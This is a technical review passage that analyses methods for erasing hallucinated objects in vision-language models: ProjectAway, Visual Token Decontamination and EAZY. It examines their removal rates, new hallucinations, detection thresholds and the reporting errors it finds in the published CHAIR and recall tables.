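Jiang and colleagues ran their main test on captions of 5,000 random COCO training images. They took the hallucinated objects from CHAIR's labels, so detector errors did not affect the results. They erased each mentioned object individually, had the model write a new caption and checked whether it still mentioned the object. Then they erased all of a caption's hallucinated objects together and, in a separate run, all its real ones.

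| Objects erased | Model | Removed when edited singly | Removed when edited together | Hallucinated objects in the captions | Real objects in the captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | InstructBLIP | – | – | 4,545 | 14,178 |
| none | LLaVA-1.5 | – | – | 4,372 | 15,053 |
| hallucinated | InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 74.3% | 2,672 | 14,189 |
| hallucinated | LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0% | 72.8% | 3,348 | 15,061 |
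| real | InstructBLIP | 16.2% | 15.0% | 5,078 | 13,864 |
| real | LLaVA-1.5 | 6.9% | 8.3% | 4,583 | 14,826 |

The last two columns count the distinct objects in the captions after all edits for an image. Erasing the hallucinated objects lowered the share of captions with at least one hallucination from 54.1% to 33.2% on InstructBLIP and from 51.1% to 35.5% on LLaVA. Even with the annotations showing which objects to erase, about a third of the captions still contained a hallucination.

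Erasing the hallucinated objects together worked less well than erasing them one at a time. The share of objects that remained rose from 17% to 26% on InstructBLIP and from 14% to 27% on LLaVA, possibly because the objects' directions overlap. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless call the two rates similar and conclude that the edits do not interfere with each other.

#### New hallucinations in the rewritten captions

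On LLaVA, 73% of the targeted hallucinations disappeared, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only 23%. The new captions must therefore contain hallucinated objects that the first captions did not mention. If the removal rate covers all objects in the count, about 1,190 of the original 4,372 hallucinated objects remained. The new captions contain 3,348, so about 2,160 of them are new. The same calculation for InstructBLIP gives about 1,170 remaining and 1,500 new hallucinations.

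The number of real objects hardly changed, rising by 11 on InstructBLIP and 8 on LLaVA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may replace a removed hallucination with an object it is more confident in. That may happen in some captions, but the overall gain in real objects was too small to match the new hallucinations.

In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a cat in a cluttered room, the first caption mentions two chairs and two people. After the edit, the caption leaves these out and mentions at least three suitcases and a pair of shoes. The paper presents this as a case where the edit keeps or adds real objects, and the example also shows how much of a caption can change when the edit targets only a few words.

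The prompt may contribute to the replacements. A model asked to describe an image in detail writes a paragraph, and if one background object has been erased, it may mention another instead. A second round of editing could target the new hallucinations, but each round requires another caption and might introduce more.

Erasing real objects also increased the number of hallucinated objects, by 12% on InstructBLIP and 5% on LLaVA. A detector that wrongly flags many real objects could therefore add hallucinations, even though those objects usually stay in the caption.

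### Why real objects resist the edit

Jiang and colleagues infer that image tokens represent hallucinated objects more weakly than real ones, which makes hallucinated objects easier to remove. The model's lower internal confidence in hallucinated objects also supports this inference.

ProjectAway subtracts an object's direction in proportion to the component already present. Suppose a hallucinated cup has a component of 1 along the "cup" direction and a real cup has a component of 4. A weight of 3.5 turns these into −2.5 and −10. If the model detected cups only from this component, the edit would suppress the real cup more strongly and make it disappear more often. Real objects in fact disappeared less often than hallucinated ones, so the model must recognise them from something that the edit leaves in place.

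#### Information in many patches

ProjectAway edits every image token that has a positive dot product with the object's direction. A real object that covers many patches is therefore edited in every patch where its direction appears, so its size would not protect it from erasure.

ProjectAway edits up to 576 tokens along one direction and removes a real object only 7% of the time. When Neo and colleagues overwrote about 33 whole tokens, LLaVA stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions. The samples differ, since Neo and colleagues chose small objects while Jiang and colleagues included the main subjects of pictures. Still, the gap suggests that the tokens hold much more information about a real object than their component along one vector.

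If each patch keeps some evidence of the object in other directions after the projection, an object with 100 patches leaves the model more evidence than an object with two. A hallucination may depend on only a few image tokens. In one example from *Hallucinatory Image Tokens*, removing three image tokens from LLaVA-1.5 made hallucinated apples and oranges disappear from the description, which then named the kiwis that were actually there.

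#### Other words for the same object

A real object can also stay in the caption under another name. If the image tokens represent people as "skier" or "girl", as the low readings for "person" suggest, subtracting the "person" direction would leave most of the evidence of them intact. When the new caption then mentions "a skier", CHAIR still counts the person as present.

This could explain a noticeable part of the low removal rate for real objects, because people are among the most common objects in COCO. Jiang and colleagues report only the overall rates, but removal rates for each class would show how much it explains. If naming is the reason, "toilet" and "stop sign", which are easy to read from their patches with the lens, should be easier to erase than "person".

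#### Copies outside the image tokens

By layer 19, the prompt's tokens have had many layers to take in information from the image, and ProjectAway does not change them. Lai and colleagues' detector uses the information about objects in those tokens. The model could use it too, and so name a real object even after ProjectAway has erased it from the image tokens.

InstructBLIP's results fit this idea. Its edit is at layer 1, before much copying can happen, and real objects disappeared 16% of the time, compared with 7% on LLaVA. But the two models also differ in the weight of the edit and in how they represent the image. Applying the same edit at an early and a late layer of one model would be a better test, although an early edit on LLaVA may damage the caption in other ways.

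#### Unstable mentions

The removal rates may also reflect how easily a caption changes. Any edit to the image tokens can alter an early word, which may change the rest of the caption. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in the caption and in the background of the scene, where the model has several plausible objects to choose from, whereas almost any caption will mention the picture's main subject. Many hallucinated objects might therefore disappear after an edit unrelated to them.

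A control could measure this by erasing an object that is in neither the picture nor the caption, such as a giraffe in a kitchen scene, with the same layers and weight, and counting how many hallucinated objects vanish. If half of them did, erasing the hallucinated object's own direction would account for only the difference between 50% and 86%. Jiang and colleagues report neither this control nor one with a random direction. The thousands of new hallucinations in the edited captions suggest that the untargeted effect is not negligible.

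#### How much support remains for the authors' reading

*reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a forum post, gives separate evidence that hallucinated objects have weak support inside the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B often answers yes when asked whether an object is in a picture, even when it is absent, but it was almost always right when it had to choose between two objects, such as a lamp and a dog. The post concludes that the model's internal state seems to register the object's absence, but the yes/no question doesn't elicit this knowledge. This is one informal study, and it tested question answering, not captioning.

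The ProjectAway data support a more limited claim, that hallucinated mentions are easier to remove than real ones. A direct test of Jiang and colleagues' interpretation would compare real objects with high and low internal confidence. If weak representation makes an object easy to erase, real objects with a score of 2% should disappear nearly as often as hallucinated ones with the same score. Jiang and colleagues computed internal confidence and removal rates for objects in COCO captions, so the comparison would need no new method.

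### Relation to linear concept erasure

ProjectAway resembles linear concept erasure, a family of methods for language models that Jiang and colleagues cite as related work. These methods assume that a concept, such as a person's gender, corresponds to a few directions in the hidden states. They use labelled examples to find those directions, then project them out so that no linear classifier can recover the concept.

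ProjectAway takes the object direction from the model's own hidden state for a word, so it needs no labelled examples and can be applied to any object that has a name. However, the vector may not capture everything the image tokens encode about the object, and it may also contain features that many nouns share. A strict projection sets the component along the direction to zero, but ProjectAway with a weight of 3.5 reverses it, which adds strong evidence against the object. ProjectAway succeeds if the caption no longer mentions the object, whereas concept erasure succeeds if a classifier can no longer find the concept.

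The vector to subtract can also come from image tokens instead of a word. In *Image Tokens Matter*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) adapted the edit to models that represent an image as entries from a fixed list, much as text consists of entries from a vocabulary. Chameleon, for example, has 8,192 image entries. They grouped entries that often occur together in COCO images, then looked at the most common group in a given picture. Entries from that group that were absent from the picture were more closely associated with the hallucinated objects than those that were present. A picture full of entries typical of kitchens, for example, might activate others that usually appear with them.

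Their method, Visual Token Decontamination, subtracts the hidden states of these absent entries from the image tokens while the model writes:

$$h'(k_i) = h(k_i) - \gamma \cos\theta_i \; h(v),$$

where $v$ is the absent entry, $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two hidden states and $\gamma$ is the weight. The formula has no condition on the sign, so a token that points away from $v$ moves towards it. The length of $h(v)$ also matters here. With the token (3, 4) and a weight of 1, the vector (1, 0) gives (2.4, 4), while (5, 0) gives (0, 4). The edit is an exact projection only if both hidden states have the same length.

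On Object HalBench, a set of 300 image questions, the edit lowered the sentence-level hallucination rate of Janus-Pro-7B from 19.3% to 10.4%, compared with 13.1% for ProjectAway. It does not need a list of objects to erase, because the picture's own entries determine the vectors. It works only on models with a fixed list of image entries, so it cannot be used on LLaVA or InstructBLIP.

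## Detecting and erasing hallucinations together

In the removal tests, the list of hallucinated objects given to ProjectAway came from COCO's annotations. Ordinary photographs have no such annotations, so Jiang and colleagues used internal confidence to choose which objects to erase, combining detection and editing in one procedure.

1. The model writes a caption.
2. The program picks out the objects that the caption mentions and computes the internal confidence of each.
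3. It flags every object below the threshold, which is 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.2 for InstructBLIP.
4. It subtracts the flagged objects' directions from the image tokens, one object after another.
5. The model writes a new caption from the edited tokens, and this caption replaces the first.

In the airliner example, only "airplane" passes InstructBLIP's threshold, so the procedure would erase the plane, the people and the fire hydrant. The plane is real and the main subject of the picture, so the result depends on how well the plane survives the edit.

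### Why false alarms do limited harm

Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose thresholds that flag some real objects as hallucinations, and they describe this as prioritizing precision over recall. That description is correct if real objects are the positive class.

Erasing every flagged object removes few real ones, even when many are flagged by mistake. By the earlier estimate, a threshold that catches half of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated objects flags 11 hallucinated and 15 real objects per 100 mentioned. When several objects are erased together, 72.8% of the hallucinated ones and 8.3% of the real ones disappear, so the edit would remove about 8 hallucinated objects and 1 real one. For InstructBLIP, with 13 hallucinated and 6 real objects flagged, it would remove about 10 hallucinated objects and 1 real one.

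Erasing real objects also adds a small number of hallucinations. In the test on 5,000 images, LLaVA's captions gained 1.4 hallucinated objects for every 100 real ones erased, and InstructBLIP's gained 3.8. At the false-alarm rates above, this works out to about 0.2 new hallucinations per 100 mentioned objects for each model.

This argument relies on removal rates averaged over all real objects, most of which score high. The low-scoring ones that the detector flags may be easier to erase, which would weaken the argument. On LLaVA, about half of these flagged real objects would have to disappear before the losses equalled the gains. Still, the objects most at risk are the small and half-hidden ones, which a reader is least likely to notice without the caption.

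### The test on 500 COCO images

Jiang and colleagues ran the procedure on 500 images from a COCO validation set, using the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." They had chosen the settings on training images, so the test images were new. They compared the results with four ways of generating captions without editing the image tokens: greedy decoding, beam search with five candidate captions, nucleus sampling, and OPERA. Nucleus sampling draws the next token at random from the most probable tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability. OPERA penalises attention patterns that tend to come before a hallucination during decoding.

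The edited model also used beam search, so the comparison with plain beam search isolates the effect of the edit.

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Greedy | 57.0% | 23.3% | 512 |
| InstructBLIP | Nucleus | 58.0% | 24.0% | 508 |
| InstructBLIP | Beam search | 53.4% | 14.6% | 564 |
| InstructBLIP | OPERA | 45.6% | 13.9% | 472 |
| InstructBLIP | Detect and erase | 43.8% | 12.5% | 419 |
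| LLaVA-1.5 | Greedy | 49.2% | 14.2% | 532 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Nucleus | 55.8% | 17.1% | 618 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Beam search | 52.4% | 15.0% | 583 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | 44.8% | 12.8% | 462 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Detect and erase | 42.0% | 12.2% | 444 |

The published table has the two CHAIR headings the other way round, with the larger numbers under CHAIR_I, apparently by mistake. The paper's other tables put LLaVA's CHAIR_S near 51% and its CHAIR_I near 15%. The printed headings would also mean that LLaVA's 583 hallucinated objects under beam search came from only 75 captions, an average of nearly eight each.

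Compared with beam search, the procedure reduced hallucinated objects by 25.7% on InstructBLIP and 23.8% on LLaVA. The reductions are smaller against greedy decoding (18% and 17%), which hallucinated fewer objects than beam search, and against OPERA (11% and 4%). The procedure's CHAIR_S lead over OPERA is 9 captions out of 500 on InstructBLIP and 14 on LLaVA. With 500 images, each CHAIR_S value has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the test does not establish that the procedure beats OPERA. The lead over beam search is about 10 points on both models and is much less likely to be due to chance.

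#### The cost of imperfect detection

Jiang and colleagues write that the reduction is similar to the one they got when the annotations identified the hallucinations. That is true of LLaVA's count of hallucinated objects, which fell by 23% with the annotations and 23.8% with internal confidence. InstructBLIP's count fell by 41% with the annotations but 25.7% with internal confidence. CHAIR_S fell less with internal confidence on both models. Relative to the unedited captions, it fell by 20% on LLaVA and 18% on InstructBLIP, compared with 31% and 39% with the annotations. If the two sets of images are comparable, detection errors removed about a third of the gain in CHAIR_S on LLaVA and more than half on InstructBLIP.

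This is the opposite of what we would expect from a detector that works better on InstructBLIP. The threshold may be poorly chosen for InstructBLIP, since Jiang and colleagues report no search over thresholds. False alarms also do more damage on that model, because erasing real objects makes them disappear more often and introduces more new hallucinations.

#### Real objects

The results for these two models don't include a count of real objects, but it can be estimated from the other figures. The count of hallucinated objects probably includes repeated mentions, because LLaVA named 0.87 distinct hallucinated objects per caption in the earlier test on 5,000 images. That rate would give about 440 for 500 images, and the reported count is 583. Dividing the count by CHAIR_I then gives the total number of object mentions. By this estimate, mentions of real objects fell from about 3,300 to 3,200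 on LLaVA (3%) and from about 3,300 to 2,930 on InstructBLIP (11%). Some of the lost mentions may be second mentions of an object that stays in the caption, so the number of real objects removed entirely may be smaller.

### LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian-1

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on two stronger models with the same 500 images. This time they also reported recall, the share of annotated objects mentioned in the captions.

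| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | Beam search | 23.8% | 6.8% | 63.12% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Detect and erase | 17.2% | 5.52% | 63.12% |
| Cambrian-1 | Beam search | 9.2% | 3.27% | 53.28% |
| Cambrian-1 | Detect and erase | 6.6% | 2.7% | 53.28% |

CHAIR_S fell by 28% on both models. LLaVA-NeXT produced 33 fewer captions with a hallucination, and Cambrian-1 produced 13 fewer. The improvement seems to carry over even to models that hallucinate less, although a difference of 13 captions is limited evidence.

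The recall figures are harder to accept. On both models, they are identical to the second decimal before and after the edit. If the 500 images contain about three annotated objects each, a single object would change recall by 0.07 points. For the figures to be correct, the rewritten captions must have gained exactly as many real objects as they lost, for both models. That is possible but unlikely, given how much the published captions change. Recall probably did not fall much, but the identical figures look more like a reporting error than a measured result.

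### What else changes in the second caption

The model rewrites the whole caption, so the edit can also change correct sentences. In one published example, an aerial view of a coast, InstructBLIP's first caption mentions several boats and four people. The second caption omits them and mentions "several cars" parked or driving along a coastal road. The procedure never scores the second caption, so it doesn't check whether the cars are in the image.

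Other examples show the same pattern on a smaller scale. LLaVA's second captions add a handbag in a bedroom, a chair beside a bench and a clock on a kitchen wall. Jiang and colleagues note that the edit sometimes adds objects that are in the picture, so some of these additions may be improvements. InstructBLIP's second caption for a living room drops a television, cups and bottles, and adds a dining table, chairs and a bookshelf.

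Some changes that a user would notice cannot affect the published CHAIR scores. InstructBLIP first describes a young woman sitting on a bench and talking on her phone, then a young man sitting on a railing, and CHAIR counts a person in both descriptions. In LLaVA's description of a kitchen, the stove goes from two burners to four and the single spoon becomes two.

Checking the new objects would take little computation on LLaVA, because the probabilities read from the original image tokens do not depend on the caption. A program could store the highest probability for each of the 32,000 vocabulary entries and look up "car" when the second caption mentions one. It could then erase the car too, or at least warn the user. Jiang and colleagues do not test this.

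The procedure roughly doubles generation time because it requires two captions and the logit-lens readings. An application can't display the caption as the model writes it, because the program may discard the first version. If no object's confidence falls below the threshold, the program can skip the second caption.

#### Attributes and other kinds of images

The evidence that erasure can correct wrong colours and numbers is a handful of examples. Jiang and colleagues searched a set of questions about images for answers that InstructBLIP got wrong, and for correct answers with low internal confidence, then edited out the attribute and asked again. They explain that there are few automatic tests for attribute errors. These selected examples show that the edit can change an answer, but not how often it corrects one. Erasing a wrong colour also makes the model guess again, and the second guess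 will sometimes be right just because one wrong option has been removed.

The coastal picture is one of three that Jiang and colleagues show from LLaVA-Bench, the 24-image collection outside COCO. The other two are a painting of the Mona Lisa, whose description no longer mentions trees in the background, and a lake, whose description no longer mentions boats. Most of each description stays the same. All three edits used the settings chosen on COCO. Three pictures without labels can't show whether the hallucination rate falls on other kinds of images.

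### EAZY: removing tokens instead of a direction

ProjectAway changes every image token that points towards an object, but only along one direction, whereas EAZY deletes a few image tokens completely. EAZY is based on the claim in *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (ICCV 2025) that about 1.5% of image tokens, or roughly nine of LLaVA's 576, cause most object hallucinations.

To find them, EAZY uses the attention that an object's word pays to the image. EAZY first measured, on 500 COCO images, how much of that attention falls inside the object's annotated box. In LLaVA-1.5, the share was above 55% from layer 10 to layer 25 and highest at layer 15. In most other layers, the attention collects on the same few image tokens whatever the word is. A middle layer therefore shows which patches the model links to a particular word.

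In the picture of the fruit stand, the three tokens that led to the hallucinated apples and oranges were on a papaya, and the logit lens decoded them as "apple" and "orange". Internal confidence would probably have scored both words high and left them in the caption, so the detect-and-erase procedure would miss this hallucination, which EAZY can remove. EAZY does not use the logit lens to find tokens, and the paper notes that the lens alone does not reveal all such tokens.

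The complete procedure needs three captions.

1. The model writes a caption, and standard language tools pick out the object words.
2. For each object word, EAZY finds the $K$ image tokens that receive the most attention from it. $K$ is 5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 for Shikra.
3. It replaces the tokens of all the objects with zeros at once, and the model writes a second caption.
4. Every object missing from the second caption counts as hallucinated.
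5. EAZY restores the image, zeroes only the tokens of the hallucinated objects, and the model writes the final caption.

When EAZY serves only as a detector, it zeroes the tokens of one object at a time, which takes an extra caption per object.

#### How well it removes and detects

The researchers tested the idea on Hall-COCO, a set of 200 COCO images chosen because models reliably hallucinate on them. Zeroing five tokens per hallucinated object removed 74% of these objects and cut the share of captions with a hallucination from 100% to 32%. Zeroing eight tokens removed about 80% of hallucinated objects and about 10% of real ones. The lost real objects tended to be small or near the edge of the picture. ProjectAway's rates on LLaVA are similar, at 86% for hallucinated and 7% for real single objects, though it was tested on ordinary COCO images.

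*Hallucinatory Image Tokens* also compares EAZY with internal confidence and with an uncertainty score based on output probability, on LLaVA-1.5.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty score | 50.6% | 50.7% | 54.8% |
| Internal confidence | 62.6% | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| EAZY | 78.8% | 78.4% | 85.5% |

EAZY gives a yes or no for each object, not a graded score, which affects its results in the last two columns. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it catches 73% of hallucinated objects and accepts 83% of real ones. Its reported AUROC, 78.4%, is the average of those two rates. If a graded detector could reach the same two rates, and its scores for real and hallucinated objects followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 87%, so the reported figure understates EAZY's performance relative to graded detectors.

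The AUPR has the opposite effect and favors EAZY. The reported value is close to the area under two straight lines, one from 100% precision at zero recall to EAZY's single result, and one from there to full recall. The usual average of precisions would be about 74%, which is below internal confidence's AUPR. Accuracy is the fairest column, but it depends on the threshold used for internal confidence. With the best threshold, an AUROC of 72.2% would allow an accuracy of about 66%, still about 13 points below EAZY's.

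That lead did not hold on ordinary captions, where EAZY's AUROC was about five points below that of internal confidence in Lai and colleagues' test. The yes-or-no output probably explains part of the reversal, and the selection of images for Hall-COCO may explain more of it.

EAZY also can't catch every hallucination. Wang and colleagues traced about a third of LLaVA's hallucinations to learned associations. These hallucinations persist when the attended patches are masked, so EAZY would classify the objects as real. EAZY catches 73% of hallucinations, which is about what we would expect if it missed these.

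#### Results on full captions

The table gives CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I, in that order, for 500 COCO images. SID is another method that changes how the model picks the next word.

| Model | Greedy | OPERA | SID | EAZY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.6% / 14.4% | 45.4% / 12.7% | 44.2% / 12.2% | 38.8% / 11.4% |
| Shikra-7B | 55.8% / 15.4% | 46.2% / 13.1% | 44.8% / 12.8% | 26.6% / 8.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 32.8% / 9.1% | 34.0% / 8.7% | 32.8% / 8.3% | 26.8% / 8.3% |

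EAZY was not compared directly with ProjectAway, but its set-up for LLaVA-1.5 is close to Jiang and colleagues'. Both used the same prompt and number of COCO images, and greedy decoding had a CHAIR_S of about 49% in both. CHAIR_S was 38.8% with EAZY and 42.0% with the detect-and-erase procedure. The images differed, and the gap is about the size of its standard error, so it is hard to tell from this evidence which method is better.

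EAZY gained almost nothing on POPE's yes/no questions, where its accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 was 84.97% and SID's was 84.82%. The paper attributes this to yes/no answers containing no object word whose attention could point to the tokens. EAZY only slightly lowered LLaVA's scores on two tests of general ability, from 1,510.7 to 1,496.2 on MME and from 64.3 to 64.1 on MMBench.

Blacking out the patches in the photograph worked about as well as zeroing the tokens, with a CHAIR_S of 39.0% compared with 38.8%. The researchers conclude that the bias comes from the image and has little to do with the vision encoder. This does not follow, because blacking out a patch also removes any error the encoder made in reading it.

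The second test replaced the attended tokens with other tokens instead of zeros. Using an average image token removed 67% of hallucinated objects, and using a token copied from a random place removed 63%, compared with 74% for zeros. So removing the original tokens matters more than what replaces them. The test did not include a control that zeroed tokens at random positions, and the same kind of control is missing for ProjectAway.

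### Later tests of ProjectAway

*Image Tokens Matter* tested ProjectAway on Janus-Pro-7B, where it cut the hallucination rate by about a third. This was the only independent test found in a limited search, but it is encouraging because both the model and the benchmark differ from those Jiang and colleagues used.

Several recent papers on reducing hallucinations leave ProjectAway out of their comparisons. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) tests against twelve methods, including OPERA and SID. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) uses six, one of which, Nullu, also works by projection. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) includes Nullu too, but its results can't be compared directly with those of Jiang and colleagues. Greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIR_S of 20.4% in *Beyond Global Editing* and 49.2% in Jiang and colleagues' test,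 probably because the captions in the newer paper are much shorter.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested a different kind of projection. They looked for a single direction that separates a model's hallucinated answers from its correct ones, then projected it out of the parts of the network that seemed to drive the errors. On held-out POPE questions, this did not reduce hallucinations in any of the three models they tried. Their analysis suggests this is because the strongest direction within each part carried only 45% to 69% of the variation linked to hallucination. Turning down the whole output of those parts instead cut hallucinations by 40% to 76% across five models.

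ProjectAway uses a separate direction for each object and edits the image tokens, so the failure of a single direction for all hallucinations does not directly apply to it. But that failure makes it less safe to assume, without testing, that projection will work on a new model.

Problems with the detector are easier to predict. By the earlier estimate, it would flag about 5 hallucinated and 23 real objects per 100 on Qwen3-VL. If the edit removed flagged objects at the same rates as on LLaVA, it would remove about 4 hallucinated objects and 2 real ones, compared with 8 and 1 on LLaVA. Nobody has measured the removal rates on Qwen3-VL, and using the edit on that model would require a new search for the layers and weight.
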